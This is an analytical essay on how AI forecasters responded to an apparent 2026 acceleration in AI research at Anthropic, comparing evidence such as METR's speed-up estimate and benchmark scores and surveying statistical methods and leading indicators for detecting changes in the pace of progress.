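|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
| Early 2026 | Lifland | AC | early 2032 | mid-2030 |
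| November 2026 | Lifland | SAR | about 2030 | 2027 |

The medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier in the first update. The stated reasons for that update mostly concern the earlier acceleration, although it looks like early recognition of the new one. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 had shown a faster trend since 2024, and new models had stayed on it. Kokotajlo therefore cut the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for AC from three years to one. At a constant doubling time of four months, this second change alone brings the date forward by six months, over a third of the total change.

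The group moved its dates slightly earlier in the summer and much earlier after METR's report. All of the group's forecasters now expected SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. According to their announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in a later post, the METR report was the biggest single influence.

Lifland's forecast moved by more than the three years shown in the table. The new date for SAR is about three years earlier than the date Lifland gave for AC in the spring, even though automating all of AI research is harder than automating its coding. Some of that gap may come from a changed assumption. In the summer, the group decided that its forecasts would assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier forecasts had been unclear on this point.

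### What Greenblatt and Todd expected

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Even people who think AI is quite useful can arrive at estimates in this range. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, put the speed-up in research engineering at 1.4 at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 by the spring at OpenAI and Anthropic. But engineering is only one input to progress, and experiments also need compute. Suppose the pace of progress grows with the square root of the effective amount of labour. If AI makes all research staff 1.6 times as fast, progress speeds up 1.26 times. To double the pace, AI would have to make them four times as fast.

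Anthropic's staff had estimated a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold speed-up of their work very unlikely, and its full title says that believing in one would radically shorten the author's timelines. Forecasters rarely state so clearly in advance which evidence would change their minds. After METR's report, Greenblatt admitted being seriously wrong and described a big update towards expecting superintelligence within one to two years.

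Benjamin Todd had also doubted that AI's help could explain the jump, and in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* he weighed it against several other explanations. Mythos Preview could have been a fluke. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and could have been catching up. Anthropic could also have raised training compute by an unusual amount, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use and was perhaps five times as large. Or models could have begun to learn general skills for long independent tasks, in which case progress on such tasks might keep accelerating.

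Distinguishing between these explanations required results from later models, which nobody outside Anthropic had in the spring. For example, a company that is catching up should slow down once it reaches its rivals' level, but the gap above the old trend line should keep widening if AI is speeding up research or if models are acquiring general skills.

### Where the thirteen months went

| Event | Date | Months since October 2025 |
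|---|---|---|
| Estimated break in Anthropic's scores | October 2025 | 0 |
| Anthropic publishes the scores of Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 6 |
| First of three later internal models finishes training | July 2026 | 9 |
| Anthropic reports a speed-up of less than 2 | August 2026 | 10 |
| Anthropic reports a speed-up of at least 1.5 | about late September 2026 | 11 to 12 |
| METR reports a speed-up of 1.9, and forecasters revise | November 2026 | 13 |

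For the first six months, outsiders could see almost no sign of the acceleration. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February. In the spring, Anthropic still fitted a single straight line through its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was the first clear departure from that line, at 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend.

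Even then, Mythos's score was consistent with both a lasting acceleration and a one-off jump. If the rate had risen to 1.9 times its old value in October, a model released six months later should be about 6 points above the old line, almost exactly where Mythos was. A one-off jump of 6 points from a larger training run would have put it in the same place. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cited leaked information that Mythos belonged to a new tier of models larger than Opus, and concluded that the jump might be temporary. Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, seemed to support this because it was only about 1 point above the old line, within the margin of error. It came from the smaller tier, so its score was weak evidence about the company's best models, but it was the only new data point outsiders had.

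A reader of the public research could also have confused the two accelerations. In April, Epoch AI confirmed the earlier one, which reasoning models had caused in 2024.

The scores of the three internal models that finished training between July and October showed insiders that the gap above the old line was still growing. Outsiders first learned some of this when Anthropic published the estimates of 1.5 and 1.7, and they did not see the scores until November. Secrecy therefore explains much of the delay after July, but less of the delay in the autumn, when forecasters had yet to make their largest revisions even though Anthropic's published estimates had already reached 1.7.

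### Whether forecasters discounted what they had

Mowshowitz argues that most of the people who revised their views in November should have done so months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for some time that AI was speeding up their research, and he asks what anyone had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to contain. On this view, the November revisions mostly corrected earlier mistakes, and METR's new evidence justified only a small part of them.

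The size of the revisions gives this charge some support. Lifland's earlier median for SAR was about 2030, which is roughly 3.6 years after METR's report if he meant the middle of that year. The same progress would take 2.1 years at 1.7 times the expected pace and 1.9 years at 1.9 times. Someone who had fully accepted the estimate for Haiku 5.5 should therefore have moved the date by less than three months when METR raised that estimate. A forecaster who moved it by about three years either had not fully accepted the earlier estimate or learned something else from METR.

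Both are likely. METR also judged that AI itself was the main cause and that no obvious bottleneck lay ahead, neither of which follows from the trend alone. METR was also an outside check on a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public. Forecasters had good reason to distrust some of the earlier evidence. Todd cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had sped them up, so high estimates from Anthropic's staff should have been adjusted downward.

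But forecasters seem to have discounted companies' claims too heavily, and they corrected mostly for exaggeration. A company may exaggerate its progress to impress investors, but it also has a reason to play down an acceleration when admitting it would trigger burdensome safety commitments. METR's finding that the August risk report understated the acceleration is consistent with the second motive. METR (2026) had already warned publicly in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. This made Anthropic's reassurances a poor reason to keep an old forecast, although it did not show that research had accelerated. In July, Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, based on the eightfold rise in code output reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*,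 though others at METR disagreed.

Forecasters also relied on one another's estimates. In the summer, Kokotajlo had to estimate how quickly AI's contribution to coding speed was growing. Anthropic's surveys suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, after a correction for Mythos. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for the slower estimates of Lifland and Greenblatt. Each of them may have had sound reasons, but forecasts that draw on one another provide less evidence than independent ones, and all three forecasters turned out to have underestimated the pace.

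Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had given Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true. Forecasters could reasonably keep that doubt and still accept the company's published estimate of its current speed, because the estimate came from test scores, while the prediction required several further things to go right.

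Only part of the thirteen-month delay was a failure of judgement. For a forecaster who gave a doubling a 40% chance in April, after Mythos, the expected pace would have been 1.4 times the old one. Few people published an estimate that high. By late September, Anthropic had announced a pace at least 1.5 times the old one. The avoidable delay was therefore between one and seven months, depending on how much weight a careful reader should have given to a single ambiguous model.

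### Whether the November revisions went too far

Toby Ord made the best-known objection to METR's headline figure. Rodriguez reports his argument that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Allowing for that gain, the AECI shows progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. By a rough calculation, Anthropic gains about 12 more AECI points a year at 1.9 times the old rate than it would at the old rate. If 5.8 of those points, nearly half, were a one-off jump at Mythos, the rest would imply a speed-up of about 1.5 times.

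METR's statement about compute does not settle this, because a company can increase its training compute at a steady average rate and still put an unusual amount into one model. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a different reply. He said that the AECI was only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had left unredacted, and not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR says that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a reasonable answer, but outsiders cannot check it without seeing that evidence.

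How much trust matters depends on where a forecaster started. According to Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like the one that occurred a chance of about 4%. Suppose someone gives a speed-up of 1.9 that 4% chance and otherwise expects 1.2. METR's confidence interval corresponds to a standard error of about 0.16 on a logarithmic scale, so a true ratio of 1.2 would be 2.9 standard errors below the estimate. The scores then favour 1.9 over 1.2 by a factor of about

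e^(2.9²/2) ≈ 65

and the forecaster's 4% should become about 73%. If Ord's allowance for a jump is right and the estimate is 1.4, the scores fit 1.2 at least as well as 1.9, and they give the forecaster no reason to go above 4%. The published chart can therefore justify a dramatic revision or none, and the choice depends on a jump that the chart cannot confirm or exclude. Forecasters who revised sharply while accepting that a jump was possible were relying mainly on METR's judgement of evidence they had not seen.

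The forecast dates also moved earlier by more than a doubling of the pace would explain. At twice the pace Lifland had expected, his 3.6 years would shrink to 1.8, which puts SAR in the second half of 2028. At Ord's 1.4 times that pace, it would arrive around the middle of 2029. For SAR to arrive in 2027, progress would have to average at least three times the pace Lifland had expected. This calculation is rough, since the earlier forecast already included some future acceleration, but it shows that the revision depends on progress speeding up further.

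Further acceleration is plausible if AI caused the first acceleration, because better models would help to build their successors sooner. It is much less likely if Anthropic was mainly catching up or had a particularly good year. The November revisions therefore depend more on the estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration than on the 1.9 figure, but the 80% estimate is less reliable. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, and METR is very unsure of it.

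Part of the measured speed-up may also come from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been behind, or may have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals had. On Epoch AI's older scores, Anthropic's best models gained about 13 ECI points a year from early 2024 to late 2025, while OpenAI's gained about 17.5 a year between GPT-4o and GPT-5. If the ratio of 1.9 carries over to the ECI, Anthropic would now be gaining about 25 points a year, only 1.4 times OpenAI's earlier pace. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

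Evidence from other companies is mixed. OpenAI's pretraining losses fell much faster in 2026, but its own version of the ECI rose only slightly faster than the public trend.

The public ECI showed little sign of a second acceleration until the autumn. In September 2026, a single straight line rising 14 points a year still closely fitted the reasoning models that had set records in Epoch AI's data. If the whole frontier had doubled its pace in October 2025, the best public model would have been about 13 points above that line by September, or about 6 points above it if models were released after a six-month delay. The pace of the public frontier had therefore not doubled by September, though this does not rule out a faster pace inside Anthropic.

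Within days of METR's report, in the 11 November 2026 issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on its index, above the earlier trend. It soon reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score. Gemini 3 Pro had held the record a year earlier with 154. A gain of 20 points in a year is about 1.4 times the previous trend, although recalculations of the index make scores from different dates hard to compare exactly. These results support an acceleration at more than one company, by an amount closer to Ord's figure than to METR's. Because they come from the newest models, they could still reflect a one-off jump, the same doubt that Mythos raised in April.

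Mowshowitz complains both that people should have revised their views earlier and that some have now gone too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while the AI Futures Project's forecasters consider it likely. Shlegeris gives superintelligence within a year about a one-in-three chance. These forecasts differ less than the reactions to them suggest, and all of them would have looked extreme in the spring.

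## Forecasting methods that adapt to a change of rate

Forecasters who have to publish a number before they can tell whether progress has sped up can avoid choosing between the old rate and a new one. They can fit the trend to recent data only, recalculate the probability of a break after each observation, or correct and combine several forecasts. These methods respond to a real change sooner than a trend line fitted to the whole history, but they usually make larger errors when the rate has stayed the same.

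### Shorter fitting windows

The fitting window is the stretch of data that a forecaster uses to estimate the trend. A long window gives a precise estimate of a rate that may be out of date, and a short one gives a noisy estimate of the current rate. The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance, so a forecaster can compare the two sources of error directly.

In the earlier example, scores scatter around the trend by 2 points and a new frontier model appears every two months. A line fitted to only the latest four models has a slope with a standard error of about 5.4 points a year, so its expected squared error is about 29. A forecaster who keeps the old rate of 14 points a year makes no error if the rate is unchanged, but if it has doubled, the error is 14 points a year and the squared error is 196. If the probability of a doubling is p, keeping the old rate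 has an expected squared error of 196p, which exceeds 29 when p is above about 15%.

If the only possible change is a rise to 18, keeping the old rate gives a squared error of at most 4² = 16, so the four-model window is the worse choice even if the rise is certain. The table shows how probable a change must be for a short window to have a smaller expected squared error than the old rate, provided that all the models in the window came out after the change.

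| Models in the window | Standard error of the slope, points a year | Threshold if the new rate is 28 | Threshold if the new rate is 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5 | 37% | never better |
| 4 | 5.4 | 15% | never better |
| 5 | 3.8 | 7% | 90% |
| 6 | 2.9 | 4% | 51% |
| 8 | 1.9 | 2% | 21% |

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that including some data from before a break often improves a forecast, because the gain in precision outweighs the bias. For example, when four models have appeared since the rate doubled, adding the two models before them lowers the expected squared error of the slope from 29 to 12. The older models pull the estimate down by 2 points a year but cut its standard error from 5.4 to 2.9. Adding a third older model raises the expected squared error to 21. If the rate has risen only to 18 points a year, the best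 window includes four older models. In general, Pesaran and Timmermann find that the window should reach further back when the break is small, when few observations have followed it, or when the data have become noisier.

Choosing the best window this way requires knowing the date and size of the break, which forecasters rarely do. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore simulated several practical methods, running each setting 5,000 times. The table compares two of them on series of 100 observations, where any break comes after the 75th. The figures are squared forecast errors relative to those of a model fitted to all the data, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

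| What happened | Only data after the estimated break | Average of forecasts from many windows |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Small break | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Large break | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Noise became four times as large | 1.21 | 1.04 |

Estimating the date of a break and dropping the data from before it works best when the break is large. After a small break, the date is so uncertain that averaging over many windows works better. In the last row, the data became more turbulent but the relationship being forecast did not change, and dropping the older, quieter data raised the squared error by a fifth. Even for large breaks, the date estimates were poor. When the break came after observation 75, the method placed it at 62 on average.

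These simulations had 25 observations after the break, while an AI forecaster may have four. With so few observations, it is best to ignore small breaks. In *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, Boot and Pick (2019) developed a test of whether allowing for a break would improve the forecast. They applied it to many macroeconomic series and found that breaks that mattered for forecasting were much rarer than standard tests suggest. A doubling of the pace of AI progress would probably matter, because after a year the old line would be 14 points too low, seven times the scatter. A rise from 14 to 18 points a year might not matter for some time.

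Short windows have already given erratic estimates on AI data. Fitting a line to each run of four consecutive record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's September data gives slopes from 7.7 to 18.6 points a year, although a single line rising 14 points a year fits the whole series closely. The lowest slope comes from the four records up to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, so a forecaster using this window would have reported a slowdown in the month when METR believes Anthropic's progress began to accelerate.

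A gentler option is to keep all the data but reduce the weight of each observation by a fixed proportion as it ages. If each model counts for 80% as much as the next one, a model released four before the latest has 41% of the latest model's weight. Choosing the percentage involves the same compromise as choosing the length of a window.

### Bayesian online changepoint detection

A forecaster can also let the data determine the window. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, introduced a method that keeps a probability for every possible run length r, the number of observations since the last break. A run length of four means that only the latest four observations say anything about the current rate. When a new observation arrives, the method takes four steps:

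1. For each run length, it predicts the observation from the data since that break, and calculates the probability π(r) of the value that actually arrived.
2. It multiplies the old probability of each run length by π(r), so that run lengths that predicted well gain.
3. It divides each result in two. A share 1 − H goes to a run that continues and is now one observation longer, and a share H goes to a new run of length zero. H is the hazard rate, the probability of a break before the next observation.
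4. It rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to one.

In symbols, before the rescaling:

P(r + 1) = P(r) × π(r) × (1 − H)

P(0) = H × Σ P(r) × π(r)

The forecast is the average of the predictions for all run lengths, each weighted by the probability of its run length. Unlike with the basic cumulative sum test, the forecaster does not need to know the new rate in advance, but does have to specify which new rates are plausible.

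Suppose a forecaster measures the annual rate of progress every six months, and the readings scatter around the true rate with a standard deviation of 4 points. The rate has been 14 for so long that the forecaster treats it as known. The forecaster expects the rate after a break to follow a normal distribution with a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 10. The next reading is 26. The table shows how the forecaster's response depends on H. The last column gives the chance that a single reading would push the probability of a break above 50% when no break had occurred.

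| Hazard rate per reading | Probability of a break after 26 | Forecast after 26 | Forecast if 28 follows | Forecast if 14 follows | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 15.6 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 5% | 49% | 18.8 | 25.4 | 14.5 | 1 in 400 |
| 10% | 67% | 20.2 | 24.8 | 14.9 | 1 in 150 |

After one surprising reading, the forecast depends largely on the hazard rate. After a second, the three forecasts almost agree, and the highest hazard rate gives the lowest forecast, because someone who expects frequent breaks also expects the new rate to end soon. If the second reading is 14 instead, all three forecasts return most of the way to the old rate, so a false alarm leads to one poor forecast.

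The method has much more difficulty detecting small changes. With a hazard rate of 5%, a reading of 18 lowers the probability of a break to 3%. The old rate fits such a reading well, while the probability for a new rate is spread over many possible values, with little on any one of them. With a narrower range of new rates, the method would detect small changes sooner but would treat very large ones as almost impossible. The 2024 acceleration gives some guidance on the range. In Epoch AI's breakpoint analysis, the rate rose by 90% on the ECI and by 40% on METR's time horizon.

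Adams and MacKay tried Bayesian online changepoint detection on borehole measurements, daily share returns and the dates of mining disasters. In the borehole data, the forecast range widened immediately after each break, because the method had few observations of the new regime. An AI forecast should widen in the same way when a break becomes likely. *Spatio-temporal Bayesian On-line Changepoint Detection with Model Selection* (2018) extends the method so that each stretch of data between breaks can follow one of several models. A forecaster could use this to compare how well a straight line and an accelerating curve fit the data since the last break.

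### What a mixture forecast means

The output is easiest to understand with only two possible rates. If there is a 30% chance that 14 points a year has become 28, the expected gain over the next year is

0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 28 = 18.2 points

A gain of 18.2 is unlikely. The index will probably rise by about 14 points or by about 28, so the forecaster should publish both possibilities with their probabilities. If the forecaster must give a single number, 18.2 minimises the expected squared error. The median, which minimises the expected absolute error, is about 15 if the outcome scatters by 2 points around either value.

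Forecasters need to calculate dates separately from rates. A milestone 28 points away takes two years at the old rate and one at the new, so if the new rate has a 30% probability, the average is 1.7 years. Dividing 28 by the expected rate of 18.2 gives 1.5 years, which is too early. The median date is still two years away, and it would jump to one year away when the probability of the new rate passed 50%. A forecaster who publishes only median dates can therefore seem to ignore the evidence for months and then overreact to a single AI model, even when updating correctly throughout.

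### Choosing a hazard rate from two breaks

With a constant hazard rate, H is 1/λ, where λ is the average number of observations between breaks. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) describes λ as the setting for the method's sensitivity. Adams and MacKay set λ to 250 for the borehole measurements and the daily share returns, and to 1,000 weeks for the mining disasters. Those series were long enough to contain several breaks. The seven years of AI trends contain about 42 two-month release periods and two changes, one of which is clearest within a single company.

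*BLAST (2025)*, a paper on detecting changes in images, recommends building the hazard rate on prior knowledge of how changes arise, and using a constant if there is none. One way to combine prior knowledge with a short record is

H = (breaks seen + a) / (periods seen + b)

where a and b describe an imaginary earlier record, a breaks in b periods. With no such record, two changes in 42 periods give 4.8%. A forecaster might borrow one from US productivity growth, whose trend changed about three times between 1970 and 2020, or roughly 1% per two months. Giving that comparison the weight of one break in 100 periods lowers the estimate to 3/142, or 2.1%. Someone who thinks that AI changes faster than national economies should give it less weight.

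With only two changes in seven years, the hazard rate (the probability that the trend breaks in a given two-month period) could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 17%. Instead of choosing one rate, a forecaster can assign probabilities to several. For the first observation after a long stable period, only the weighted mean of those rates matters, so equal weights on 1%, 5% and 10% give the same result as a single rate of 5.3%. High rates contribute most to this mean, so a forecaster who is unsure how often trends break should respond faster than one who is sure that breaks are rare. For example, a forecaster who thinks 1% and 10% equally likely should start with 5.5%.

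The hazard rate also has to match the spacing of the data. If models are released every two months, a rate of 5% per release corresponds to about 2.5% per month. If developers start to release models monthly, a forecaster who keeps the rate at 5% per release is in effect assuming that breaks have become twice as common.

A forecaster can test different hazard rates by running the method over past data and comparing the forecast errors and false alarms. But two breaks in a series are too few to identify the best hazard rate, and the one that scores highest may do so by chance. Publishing the forecast for both a low and a high hazard rate is more useful. In the earlier example of an index whose rate doubles, hazard rates of 1%, 5% and 10% gave probabilities of 23%, 61% and 77% after two models that the rate had doubled, and expected rates of 17.2, 22.5 and 24.8 points a year. After a third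 model, all three expected rates are close to 28.

### Correcting forecasts after repeated errors

Economists often adjust a model's forecasts without re-estimating the model. In an intercept correction, the forecaster adds the latest error, or an average of recent errors, to the next forecast. In *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, Clements and Hendry (1996) study both this method and models of the changes in a series rather than its levels. They argue that analyses that assume an unchanging economy ignore the cause of some of the most dramatic forecasting failures.

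The table applies both ideas to the index with a scatter of 2 points and gives the typical (root-mean-square) forecast error in points. In the last two columns, the rate has doubled to 28 points a year and the forecaster has seen two models since then.

| Method | Next model, no change | A year ahead, no change | Next model, rate doubled | A year ahead, rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old line | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.3 | 18.8 |
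| Old line plus the latest error | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 14.3 |
| Latest score plus the latest gain, repeated | 4.9 | 18.5 | 4.9 | 18.5 |

Adding the latest forecast error to the new forecast halves the error for the next model after the rate of progress doubles, and adds less than a point of error when the rate has not changed. It improves the year-ahead forecast much less, because it raises the trend line without making it steeper, which would be right only after a one-time shift in level. Forecasters corrected the solar scenarios this way year after year.

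Assuming that the latest gain will repeat corrects the slope, but it multiplies the noise in the two scores used to calculate that gain. A year ahead, the errors are about as large as those of an outdated trend line. A forecaster who wants to correct the slope therefore needs to average over more models, and must again choose how large a window to use.

A forecaster who waits for repeated errors in one direction is less likely to correct for noise. If the old line is right and errors are independent, four models in a row will all be above it one time in 16. But a rule that counts only the direction of errors treats four misses of half a point like four misses of five points, so it reacts to a large change more slowly than a cumulative sum test does. No correction can help with a break that happens after the forecaster has published the forecast.

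### Combining forecasts

A forecaster can also average the old rate with the estimate from a short window. If the rate has changed by Δ with probability p, and the short window's estimate has variance V, the weight on the short window that minimises expected squared error is

w = pΔ² / (pΔ² + V)

For a 30% chance of a doubling and a window of four models, the weight w on the short-window estimate is 67%. The expected squared error is about 19, compared with 29 for the short window alone and 59 for the old rate. If the possible rise is only to 18, the weight falls to 14% and the improvement over the old rate is slight. A weighted average can therefore use evidence that is too noisy to rely on alone.

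The next table shows a test of a simple version of these methods on Epoch AI's scores. One forecast extends a line through all the records since GPT-4, and the other extends a line through only the last four.

| Forecast made | Forecast for | All records | Last four records | Average | Actual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2025 | 145.0 | 166.4 | 155.7 | 155.1 |
| October 2025 | June 2026 | 158.5 | 155.7 | 157.1 | 162.5 |

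In December 2024, the last four records included models from before and after the jump to reasoning models. The line fitted to those four turned the jump into a slope of 24 points a year, while the line through all the records rose by only 8 points a year. Averaging the two forecasts nearly cancelled out their errors. In October 2025, both lines were too low, so the average could not be better than the closer of the two. Averaging protects against choosing the wrong window, but not against a change that none of the windows reflects. The test uses Epoch AI's recalculated scores, which forecasters did not have at the time.

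Ho and colleagues made a similar check by extending the frontier trend from the start of September 2024, a date they chose as the most unfavourable because it fell just before the first reasoning models. The extended trend slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

Economists have compared such methods on many more series. *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2013) asks whether forecasters should try to detect recent breaks or use methods that work without detecting them. In its detection strategy, the forecaster runs a cumulative sum test after every observation. When the test signals a break, the forecaster waits for a few observations, then gradually moves from the model fitted to all the data to one fitted only to data since the signal. If an AI forecaster using releases that come every two months waited for two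 releases and phased in the new forecasting model over the next three, the forecast would rely fully on that model ten months after the signal.

On simulated data and a large number of British and American economic series, this strategy improved forecasts only slightly. Eklund and colleagues preferred methods that do not depend on detecting a break. Averaging forecasts over all possible estimation windows was sometimes the best of these, and it lost little accuracy when there was no break. They also cite work by Clark and McCracken in which model averaging was consistently among the best methods, and fixed rolling windows among the worst.

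Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2013) compared break models on 60 macroeconomic series and found that none was consistently best. Modelling the breaks explicitly was important in many cases, while simple rolling windows did well in many others. The models also gave different probabilities to future breaks (the hazard rate), which explains part of the differences between their forecasts.

Forecasters who combine several curve shapes may not be able to use past accuracy to decide how much weight each should get. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's time-horizon results: steady exponential growth, two that accelerate and one that levels off. All four fit about equally well. Exponential growth gives July 2032 as the average date for a 50% horizon of 125 years, a length that some forecasters associate with automated coding. A quadratic curve gives December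 2029. Weighting these two equally gives an average in the spring of 2031, and raising the quadratic curve's weight to 80% makes it nine months earlier. The time-horizon data can't show which weights are right, so forecasters have to justify them with evidence about what is driving progress.

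## Indicators and working rules that bring recognition forward

If AI is speeding up AI research, people inside a laboratory will work differently months before they finish a better model. A forecaster who watches how they work could therefore recognise a change in the pace of progress earlier than one who watches only benchmarks. But most available indicators measure how much people use AI or how useful they find it, and both can rise without faster progress.

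### Controlled trials

The most direct way to find out how much AI helps is to let people use it for some tasks and not for others. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of METR's 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

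Those results are out of date, because the developers used AI tools from the first half of 2025. In August 2025, METR started a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because developers withheld from the trial some of the tasks that AI helps with most.

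Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take ten hours each. AI cuts two of them to two hours each and saves 5% on the rest, so it saves 20% overall. If the developer withholds those two tasks, the trial measures a saving of only 5%. Other developers refused to take part. METR attributes these refusals mainly to higher expectations of AI, but it had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

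The trial therefore became less reliable as AI became more useful, and a similar trial could easily miss a large acceleration. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, trials with fixed tasks, and trials in which each developer works entirely with or entirely without AI. Even a perfect trial would measure only how fast people finish tasks, which is one of several inputs to AI progress. Forecasters would find it more useful as a check on evidence that is easier to collect, such as people's reports of their own speed.

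### Staff estimates of their own speed-up

Employees use new models before outsiders see them, so their estimates of their own productivity could be among the earliest signs of an acceleration. The Decoder reports that Anthropic surveyed 130 employees in March 2026, and their median estimate was that Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold. Anthropic thought the real figure was a little lower. In October, employees using the best internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the staff estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

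These figures need at least two corrections before they can be used to estimate the pace of research. Developers in the 2025 trial thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but they worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. Research also depends on computing power, which faster staff do not increase. In a rough formula by Ryan Greenblatt, the pace of research grows with researchers' speed raised to the power 0.55.

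With both corrections, the fourfold estimate from the March survey implies that AI made research 1.7 times as fast, and the twelvefold estimate from the October polls implies 3.1 times. METR's central estimates imply that the true figure in October was about 1.6. A forecaster who corrected the March survey would therefore have come close to the October pace seven months early, while the corrected October polls would have given almost twice METR's figure.

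In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR judged that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, and criticised the sample size, the framing and the level of detail of the questions. Asking the same employees the same questions every month would help, because a constant bias cancels out when a forecaster compares successive answers. The March and October figures came from a survey and informal polls, so part of the rise between them may reflect who answered and how carefully.

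### Code output

Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Kwa reports that output per person rose quickly, from 2.5 times the earlier level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

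Kwa's estimate of what this means for research starts from a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

U = M^β

M is the factor by which code output rises, β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the factor by which their total research output rises. The formula assumes that AI helps only with code. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, research output per person rises by a factor of 2.83.

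Kwa's estimate of U hardly depends on how easily coding can replace other research work. If it is a poor replacement, researchers will have moved most of their time to other work, so producing eight times as much code requires each hour of coding to be about 23 times as productive. U is then 2.75. If coding is a good replacement, researchers will spend most of their time on it, each hour needs to be only about five times as productive, and U is 2.91. The differences in productivity and in time spent coding nearly cancel because 8 happens to be close to e², or about 7.4. If AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, U falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

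Under Greenblatt's formula, a 2.83-fold speed-up for researchers becomes a 1.77-fold speed-up for research as a whole. AI may also write more lines of code to do the same job. Developers in the 2025 trial wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 applies to Anthropic, useful code rose 4.4-fold and research became 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the recent rise, because AI already wrote most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level.

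The code figures therefore suggested in July that AI was making research 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast, a range that includes the 1.6 implied by METR's report four months later. Without the correction for longer code, the same formulas give 1.3 for the end of 2025 and 1.6 for early 2026, so quarterly figures on code output from Anthropic would have given outsiders a first hint before Mythos Preview.

This is a single success, and Kwa gives reasons the method could fail. Researchers may write a lot of code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. They may also spend more time coding because AI has made it more fun. A commenter on Kwa's post describes a team that can test more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often. At such a company, code output would rise steeply and set off a false alarm.

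### Public rates of discovery

If AI makes researchers more productive, they should also make discoveries faster. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for this acceleration in public records (*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*). They marked January 2026 as a possible breakpoint and looked for changes in the slope of the trend across all discoveries, whether or not anyone had credited AI with them. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably remain.

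They found the sharpest acceleration in reports of software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. The table shows the number of reports for four projects and companies. The annualised increase assumes that reports continue at the same rate for the rest of the year.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Annualised increase | Share of 2026 reports marked as AI finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
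| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | 8-fold | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | 11-fold | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | 2.8-fold | 11% |
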